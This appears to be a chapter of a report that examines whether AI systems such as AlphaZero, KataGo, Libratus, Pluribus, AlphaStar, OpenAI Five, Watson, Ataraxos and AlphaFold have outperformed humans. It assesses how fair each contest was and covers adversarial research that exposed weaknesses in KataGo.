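AlphaGo Zero's design still relied on features of Go. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how the game works, so every position could provide eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed such devices. AlphaZero used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and started with only the rules of each game and a suitable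 format for its board and moves. Each trained version then played 100 games against a leading program.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | none | 40 |

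The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. VentureBeat reported 13 days of training for Go for the version published in 2018.

The chess match drew complaints because Stockfish had little memory for storing positions and had to spend a fixed minute on every move. DeepMind later ran a fairer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver, Hubert and their colleagues suggest that averaging position evaluations suits neural networks, which sometimes evaluate positions badly, because many of the errors cancel out. Alpha-beta search can instead carry the largest error through to the final decision.

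AlphaZero used the same method for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and none of them could play the other two. The chess network takes in an 8 by 8 board and chooses among 4,672 coded moves, while the Go network takes in a 19 by 19 board and chooses among 362. The chess network could not play Go at all, because a Go position does not fit into it. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), called the program "a single system", which is true only of the method. Each trained network was as narrow as Deep Blue, although *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong.

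AlphaZero still used the rules during its search to work out which moves were legal, what position followed and whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned a substitute for those rules. One part of its network turns the board into a large set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move and produces a new set, and a third predicts move probabilities and a value from any set. Training requires only that these predictions are accurate, so the numbers need not describe an actual board.

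MuZero still relied on some of the rules. The program received a list of legal moves for the current position, though not for the positions it simulated, and the game software determined the winner. After a million training steps, it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. What it had learned still worked when it searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

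The same method, again with separate training for each game, worked on 57 Atari video games. After 12 hours of training, MuZero beat random play by about 20 times as much as human testers did in the median game. The testers were not champions, so this does not show that MuZero was superhuman in the strict sense.

### The weak player that beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns much as AlphaZero does, with some features designed for Go, and many professionals study with it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to find an opponent that could beat KataGo without being good at Go.

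The researchers trained this opponent, called an adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal numbers. They started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when the adversary won often enough.

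The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding such passes. They then trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A human player would see the danger in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

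This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. At 10 million visits a move, which would take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

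Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would almost guarantee a professional a win against anyone. Other players have used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

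In December 2022 Wu began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits a move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move.

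In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense after much more training, and also tested two other defenses. They estimate that KataGo needs only about 64 visits a move to be superhuman in ordinary play.

| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
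| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary got it to give away two stones needlessly, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

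Over the nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary. The program learned to handle almost every attack it had met, but a new adversary beat it after using less than 5% as much computation. The training did help somewhat, since the new adversary won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. The last adversary from the nine rounds did better against heavy search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

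Tseng and colleagues used the new kind of network to test Wu's explanation for the weakness. Go programs normally use networks that analyze the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Wu suggested that these networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals but had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter positions that neither side would create. If they are right, self-play in Go lacks the variety that dice add in backgammon.

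These defeats led one writer on the forum LessWrong to argue that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. An expert who knows the trick can beat KataGo regularly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is better than every human. But the researchers could practice endlessly against a fixed version of the program that never learned from its losses. No human opponent would grant that advantage, and Kasparov objected to much smaller ones when he played Deep Blue.

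That advantage helps explain how the researchers found the weakness, but it does less to excuse it. Pelrine did not need endless practice to use the attack, and a strong human who lost a ring of stones to it once would watch for it in the next game. KataGo is still far better than any person at ordinary Go, including against professionals who try their hardest but don't know the attack. It is superhuman under those conditions, but not in its worst-case play. Against an opponent who had studied the attack, a human professional might be a safer bet than KataGo.

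## How fair were the contests in poker, StarCraft and Dota?

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a program and a person face much the same task. Poker players hide their cards. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, each side sees only part of the map and everyone acts at once, so playing well takes speed as well as good judgment. Programs have beaten professionals at all three games since 2017, but the conditions varied a lot, so some wins are better evidence of skill than others.

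### Five tests of a fair contest

Both sides should have the same information. A program that receives a list of every visible enemy unit has an easier job than a person who has to search the screen for them. Both should also have comparable speed and precision, because a player who can give a hundred accurate orders a second can win with a poor strategy. They should play by the full rules, without the developers removing whatever the program can't handle.

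A match also needs enough games to rule out luck, and the number depends on the game. If two teams are equally good and a game can't end in a draw, a given team will win 2-0 a quarter of the time. In poker, where the better player often gets the worse cards, even a thousand hands give very little evidence of who is better.

The last test is whether opponents had time to adapt. A program may have trained on millions of games, while its human opponent first plays it on the day of the match, as Kasparov did with the 1997 version of Deep Blue. KataGo looked unbeatable at Go until researchers had time to search for a weakness.

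A result can fail some of these tests and still be impressive, but each failure narrows what it proves.

### Bluffing and regret

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player wins the pot by having the best hand at the end or by getting everyone else to fold. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

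A chess player can judge a move from the position alone, but a poker player has to consider what they would have done with other cards, because the opponent is trying to infer their hidden cards from the bets. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents will fold whenever that player bets. Good players therefore bluff, but not so often that opponents would profit by calling every time.

A toy game shows how a program can learn the right amount. Alice and Bob each put $1 in the pot. Bob always has a king. Alice gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Bob can't see which. Alice can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another $1. If she bets, Bob can fold or match the bet, and if he matches it the higher card wins.

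Alice should always bet with an ace, since betting can't cost her anything. With a queen, she loses $1 if she checks. If she bluffs, she wins $1 when Bob folds and loses $2 when he calls.

In counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the strongest poker programs, a program plays both sides. For every decision, it calculates each action's regret, which is what the action would have earned minus what the current strategy earns on average. It adds up the regrets over many rounds and chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. Suppose Alice begins by bluffing with half her queens and Bob by calling half her bets.

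| With a queen | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often Alice bluffs | 50% | 100% | |
| How often Bob calls | 50% | 100% | |
| Value of bluffing | -$0.50 | -$2.00 | |
| Value of checking | -$1.00 | -$1.00 | |
| Average for her strategy | -$0.75 | -$2.00 | |
| Regret for bluffing | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Regret for checking | -0.25 | +1.00 | 0.75 |

After round 1, only bluffing has positive regret for Alice, so she bluffs every time in round 2. Bob has also learned that calling does better than folding, so he always calls, and her bluffs fail. Her total regrets are now 0.25 for bluffing and 0.75 for not bluffing, so in round 3 she bluffs a quarter of the time.

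The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages settle. Alice ends up bluffing with a third of her queens, and Bob calling two thirds of her bets. Neither can then gain by changing, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and takes turns in each seat can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The full method also weights each regret by how likely the deal and the other player's choices are to lead to that decision.

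### Libratus

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so no program can calculate regrets for all of them. Brown and Sandholm (2017), two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a program called Libratus that first solved a simplified game to get a rough plan. The simplified game included only some bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical, sorting the 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. During play, Libratus followed the rough plan in the early rounds, then worked out a more detailed strategy for the hand in progress from the third round onward. With the rough plan alone, it did no better than the best earlier program, but with the detailed strategies added, it clearly beat that program.

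In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. The four shared $200,000, most of which depended on their results. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes, was $100. HPCwire's *Carnegie Mellon AI Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the program's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, or $14.72 a hand, which agrees with that average.

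Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, so an equally skilled program would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so well. That implies a standard error, the typical error due to luck, of about 40 thousandths. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides changed their play during the match. But the lead was between three and four times the standard error, and the program also beat each of the four players individually.

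The match was fair by most of the other tests. Libratus saw only its own cards and the shared ones. Players took turns, so quick reactions gave it no advantage. Both sides started each hand with $20,000 in chips, whatever had happened before. This made the hands comparable, but it also meant nobody had to play with a short stack or protect a lead, as people do in tournaments.

Adaptation is harder to judge. Each professional played about 30,000 hands, which is plenty of time to look for weaknesses, but Libratus also improved. Every night it chose up to three bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that its plan handled only roughly, and it computed proper responses to them. Communications of the ACM reported that this foiled the professionals, whose basic strategy was to find such gaps. Unlike the researchers who beat KataGo, they faced a program that kept changing. Still, the repairs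 were automatic and worked against any opponent, so it seems fair to count them as part of the program's skill.

Libratus also used tactics that people had not thought were good. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about inventive programs, it made aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not part of top-level play at the time.

### Pluribus and the problem of luck

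Two-player poker is mainly for specialists, and most people play against more than one opponent. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, also by Brown and Sandholm, introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player tables. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

With more than two players, following a Nash equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. A game can have many equilibria, and if each player follows a different one, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. The claim that Pluribus is superhuman therefore depends on its results, and poker results are very noisy.

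In its main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands and won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, which professionals consider a very high win rate. But if a player's result varies from hand to hand with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, the standard error of the average is 10 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.1 big blind. Pluribus's win rate was only about half of that, so nobody could have distinguished it from luck by the chip count alone.

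Brown and Sandholm used a technique called AIVAT to remove some of the luck. Suppose Pluribus wins 6 big blinds on a hand whose cards are worth 4 more to it than an average deal. AIVAT counts only 2 of those big blinds, because the other 4 came from the deal. Over all possible deals these corrections average out to zero, so they reduce the noise without favoring either side. AIVAT can make a similar correction for the program's own random choices, because the program's strategy is known exactly, but it can't do this for people.

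AIVAT reduced the standard error to 0.025 big blinds. Reducing it that far from the 0.1 in the example without AIVAT would take 16 times as many hands. The win rate was 1.9 standard errors above zero, for a one-tailed p-value of 0.028, which narrowly passes the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 0.097 big blinds.

In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not team up, because they had no information about who the other players were. The men lost an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Of the two individual losses, only Elias's was statistically significant.

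Thirteen professionals took part in the main test, five at a time, over 12 days. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn their habits, but Pluribus never adapted its strategy to its opponents. Its results stayed fairly steady, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that nobody found a weakness. But the average player had only about 3,800 hands to find one, roughly an eighth as many as each Libratus player had.

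Scientific American's *Humans Fold* quotes Brown calling the result "a superhuman performance". That goes slightly too far under the strict definition used here. Pluribus won money at tables of excellent players, but the money may have come mostly from the weaker ones. Because AIVAT doesn't work on people, the experiment could not measure how well each human did, and one of them may have been winning faster than Pluribus.

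### AlphaStar's exhibition and its later test

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies of up to hundreds of units, in games that usually last about ten minutes. They choose one of three races, each with its own units and strategies. Earlier programs had tried to win by doing things no person can, such as taking tens of thousands of actions a minute or seeing the entire map at once, but none had beaten a professional.

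DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games, which by itself made it better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then improved it through a form of self-play. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, because strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. DeepMind therefore kept almost 900 past versions in a "league" and made the main programs practice against them. The league also contained programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others, much like the adversary that researchers later used against KataGo.

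In January 2019 DeepMind showed ten games that an early version of AlphaStar had played the month before against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar won all ten. But it did not have to move a camera around the map to see its units, as people do, and it faced looser limits on how often it could act. It played only one race on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. The exhibition plainly fails several of the tests. MaNa did beat a prototype that had to use a camera, but one loss doesn't prove that the camera made the difference.

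DeepMind set stricter conditions for the version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature*. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. They worked out the rules with professional players and Blizzard, the game's maker. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to respond to a sudden attack.

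Some differences between AlphaStar and human players remained. AlphaStar read lists of units and their properties instead of pictures, including facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armor upgrades. It could select any group of its units wherever they were. It averaged fewer actions a minute than its opponents, but it didn't have to waste clicks as people often do. TLO thought AlphaStar's control was precise but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve, and he called the new conditions very fair. He was hardly neutral, since he had joined the project and is one of the paper's authors, but he had also played the earlier version and could compare the two.

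This version of AlphaStar played on Blizzard's public servers under anonymous accounts, with 30 games for each race in the final test. DeepMind (2019) said the system used "the same maps and conditions as human players". It played on four of the seven maps then in use, and human players also had to select at least four. Its ratings were higher than those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

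That leaves about 180 people above it, including TLO, whose rating was 6,336. AlphaStar's three versions, one for each race, were rated from 5,835 to 6,275. By Blizzard's formula, the best of them would win about 46% of its games against him and the worst about 19%. In this report's terms, AlphaStar was high-human at StarCraft. DeepMind never showed that it could beat the best players under these conditions.

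AlphaStar's opponents also had no chance to adapt, because they didn't know they were playing it. DeepMind hid its identity to measure its ordinary strength, and stopped an earlier round of testing when players recognised it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a "hero" with special abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

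OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 through ten months of self-play. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2-0. OpenAI's paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), concludes that self-play can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task.

OpenAI's program and OG played a restricted version of Dota. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117. Much of a professional team's skill lies in choosing heroes that work well together and counter the other side's, so OG could use only a small part of what it knew. OpenAI also removed several items that let one player control more than one unit, because supporting them would have been technically awkward. Programmers had written fixed rules for some of the program's decisions, such as the order in which its heroes bought items. Berner and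 colleagues reply that the program would probably have been better if it had learned these decisions too.

About 7.5 times a second, OpenAI Five received some 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, rather than images from a screen. Human players can find nearly all the same information, but they have to move around the map and click on things to get it. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes and received almost identical data, so they didn't have to pass information to one another about what was happening. The program also sent its orders directly to the game, without having to aim a mouse.

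OpenAI slowed the program down. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth frame, so at least 133 milliseconds passed between decisions. In 2018, OpenAI had also lengthened the program's reaction delay from 80 to about 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to a person's. Berner and colleagues argue that the remaining differences don't significantly bias the comparison. They say they were studying strategy rather than vision, and that drawing every frame as a picture would have multiplied the computation needed for training many times over. That is a good reason not to use pictures, but it doesn't affect whether the match was fair.

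Two games are also a small sample. Even if OG had been 60% likely to win each game, OpenAI Five would have won 2-0 in 16% of matches.

Berner and colleagues recognized that one match could not show how the program would cope with unusual play. From April 18 to 21, they let anyone challenge it online under the same restrictions. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. But 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had really started. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

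Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five in an event that lasted only four days. They won 42 games between them, so some teams must have won more than once. A few months later, Brown and Sandholm noted that people had learned to beat both the Dota and StarCraft programs as they gained experience against them. They suggested that this was because the programs' training methods don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, so the resulting strategies may be easy to exploit. Like KataGo, OpenAI Five was probably much stronger in ordinary play than against an opponent who knew its weaknesses.

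### Watson's buzzer

Speed had been an issue years earlier on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In February 2011, IBM's computer Watson played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue aloud, and then a light comes on when contestants may buzz. The first to buzz gets to answer, and anyone who buzzes too early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson couldn't hear or see, so it received each clue as text when the clue appeared to the other contestants, and an electronic signal when the buzzers opened. It could then press a real buzzer with a mechanical plunger in about a hundredth of a second, while people take about a fifth of a second to react to a light.

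IBM pointed out that good players don't wait for the light. They listen to the host and time their press to the end of the last word, which Watson could not do. A person with perfect timing could therefore buzz in before Watson, but nobody can do that consistently. Since champions know the answers to most clues, much of a match between them depends on who buzzes first. The producers also left out clues that relied on sound or pictures.

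Watson's answers were good enough to compete with the champions, which was a real achievement for a computer in 2011. But the match doesn't show who knew more. In a better test, all three contestants would have written down their answers to the same clues.

### Is speed an unfair advantage?

Some people would say these complaints are misplaced. Nobody thinks a calculator cheats at arithmetic by being fast, since speed is most of what makes it useful. Deep Blue also owed its win over Kasparov largely to speed. A machine that reacts faster than a person really is better at any task where fast reactions matter. Someone who needs a program to stop a car or block a computer attack would be foolish to slow it down to human speed.

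The opposing argument is that speed can turn the game into a different one. Vinyals and colleagues note that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind. Weak units may become unstoppable if a player can control a hundred of them perfectly, and a strategy that depends on distracting the opponent is worthless if the opponent can watch everything. A program with such abilities might win without learning much of the strategy that made the game interesting to researchers.

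Vinyals and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained versions of AlphaStar with different limits on how fast they could act. Stricter limits made the program weaker, but so did looser ones. The researchers suggest that a faster program may spend its training perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

Speed is therefore a fair advantage if the claim is that a machine can win the game, but it has to be excluded if the claim is that the machine has better judgment, which is what people usually care about when they ask whether a program is intelligent. Watson, OpenAI Five and the exhibition version of AlphaStar support the first claim much better than the second.

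### Stratego, Generals.io and drone racing

More recent contests have avoided many of these problems. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. Programs like Libratus track every hand an opponent could hold, and hold'em has 1,326 of them. This approach doesn't work in Stratego, which has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. An earlier industrial project had cost millions of dollars without surpassing the best human players.

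*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learned by playing against itself, and a second network learned to predict the hidden pieces from an opponent's moves. Before each move, Ataraxos generates many plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces, tries its options against each and shifts toward the moves that do best.

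Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This calculation assumes that the games were independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer could learn from each one.

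The conditions favored him in that respect. The games took place over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare, and the researchers told him the program would not adapt to his play. His fee was a modest $1,000, plus $100 for a win and $50 for a draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. A version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

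This is about as clean a result as any in the history of computer games. Players take turns, so reflexes don't matter, and the margin is too large to be luck. The program may still have flaws that an opponent could exploit, because one man searched for them for only three weeks, a much weaker search than the automated one that found KataGo's.

A program for Generals.io, a browser game in which players expand across a mostly hidden map in real time, had a longer public test. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered it in the game's public rankings for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189-67 and 32-18. Players had weeks to study it, which OpenAI Five's challengers did not.

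Speed also affects fairness in physical sports. In April 2025 a self-flying drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout race in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including former Drone Racing League champions. It steered using a single forward-facing camera, which gave it roughly the view a pilot has through video goggles. But its computer was on board, so it avoided the delay of sending video to a pilot and waiting for the pilot's thumbs to move. A knockout event also has only a few short races, and one crash can decide it. The drone was fast enough to beat champions that day, but its win is far less evidence than Ataraxos provided.

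### What each result supports

| Contest | Information | Speed and precision | Rules | Amount of play | Time to adapt | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 2011 | Clues as text | Much faster buzzer | No sound or picture clues | 2 games | Very little | Can win the quiz against champions, with help from the buzzer |
| Libratus, 2017 | Equal | Little effect | Two players, chips reset each hand | 120,000 hands | 20 days, but the program improved too | Superhuman at this form of poker |
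| Pluribus, 2019 | Equal | Little effect | Six players, chips reset each hand | 10,000 hands, corrected for luck | About 3,800 hands each | Wins money from tables of top professionals |
| AlphaStar, exhibition | No need for a camera | Looser limits | One race, one map | 10 games | 5 games each | Can beat professionals, with large advantages |
| AlphaStar, *Nature* version | Nearly equal | Limited, but still precise | Full game on four maps | 30 games per race | None | Better than 99.8% of ranked players |
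| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | Everything visible at once | Delayed, but no mouse to aim | 17 of 117 heroes | 2 games | One match | Can beat the world champions at a reduced game |
| OpenAI Five, public games | Same as against OG | Same as against OG | Same as against OG | 7,257 games | 4 days | Beats nearly every team at a reduced game, but has weaknesses |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | Equal | Little effect | Full game | 20 games | 3 weeks against a fixed program | Superhuman at Stratego |
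| Delft drone, 2025 | Similar camera view | No human reaction delay | Same course | A few races | Very little | Can win a race against former champions |

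## What did AlphaFold do better than scientists, and what did it change?

A game ends with a winner, so it is fairly easy to tell whether a program beats people at it. AlphaFold has no opponent. Its task is to work out the shape of a biological molecule that already exists, and scientists check its answer by measuring the molecule in a laboratory.

### The protein folding problem

Proteins carry out many of a cell's tasks, such as copying DNA and moving substances in and out. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so chemists want to know the shape of the place where a drug might fit.

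Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the pattern the rays make. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Scientists have sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins but have measured the structures of fewer than 0.1% of them. Human proteins have had more attention, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered only 17% of their amino acids by 2021.

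Since a protein's sequence determines its shape, a computer should be able to calculate the shape. In 1969, the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying every possible shape would take far too long. A chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, so checking 10^13 of them a second would take about 3 × 10^26 years. Simulating the physical forces also proved too slow and too inaccurate for most proteins.

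Evolution provides better clues. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, even when their sequences differ greatly. Suppose amino acids 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes number 12 bulkier, the protein may stop working unless number 80 becomes smaller. The two positions will therefore tend to change together across many species, and a program that detects this can guess that they touch. For years such guesses were unreliable because positions can also change together for other reasons. From about 2010, methods that analyzed all pairs of positions at once identified the touching pairs much more accurately.

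### How AlphaFold 2 works

The first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, then a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted those distances. DeepMind completely redesigned the system for 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new version, AlphaFold 2, which uses a single network to predict the positions of atoms from amino acid sequences.

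AlphaFold starts by searching databases for sequences related to the target. One database holds 2.2 billion sequences. AlphaFold then arranges the matches in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It can also use measured structures of similar proteins, but it does nearly as well without them.

A second table, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target. For a protein with 300 amino acids, that makes 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two amino acids relate to each other. The network updates both tables in 48 rounds. In each round, positions that change together in the first table alter the matching entries in the second, and the second table influences how the network reads the first.

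The pair entries also have to agree with one another. Chemists measure distances this small in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The network therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and does the same with every other amino acid in place of B. DeepMind arranged the calculation in triangles to make such rules easy for the network to learn, but did not program in the rule about distances.

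The last part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. The pieces don't have to stay joined as they move, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone. AlphaFold then feeds its results back through the whole network, making four passes in all.

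AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score is the network's learned prediction of how closely its structure will match the measured distances around that amino acid. On 10,795 proteins newer than its training data, average confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy. Biologists can therefore use the scores to judge which parts of a prediction to trust.

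DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited their results since the 1970s. It then had the network predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on both these and the archive's structures. Training took about 11 days. AlphaZero needed only the rules of a game because the rules determine who won. A computer has no comparable way to check whether a predicted fold is right, so AlphaFold depended on five decades of laboratory work.

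### The 2020 blind test

Researchers had claimed success at predicting protein structures before, sometimes for proteins whose structures they already knew. To prevent this, John Moult and other scientists set up a blind test in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organizers send out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet published. Entrants typically have three weeks to predict each structure, and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that the organizers choose proteins that are harder to predict than a typical newly measured one.

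The main measure, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted backbone over the measured one as closely as possible and find the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 92% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100)/4, or 83.

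Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, give a rough guide to these scores. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 means most details are right too. They put experimental accuracy at about 95, while Hill and Stein report that CASP's assessors had long put it at 90.

Winning teams rarely had average scores above 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its typical backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entry. Both figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. AlphaFold 2's error was less than the width of a carbon atom. On a larger set of 3,144 newly published proteins with no close relative in the training data, its median error was 1.46 Å.

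The predictions were so good that some assessors were suspicious. One of them, Nick Grishin, remarked during the test that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory was able to check with a microbial protein whose structure nobody knew, so DeepMind could not have copied the answer. The laboratory had collected X-ray data on the protein almost ten years earlier but had never managed to work out the structure. With AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, the laboratory solved it easily.

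### Superhuman compared with whom?

Nobody can look at a sequence of 300 amino acids and predict where the atoms will go. Even a fairly bad program is therefore superhuman compared with an unaided person, so calling a program superhuman on that basis means little.

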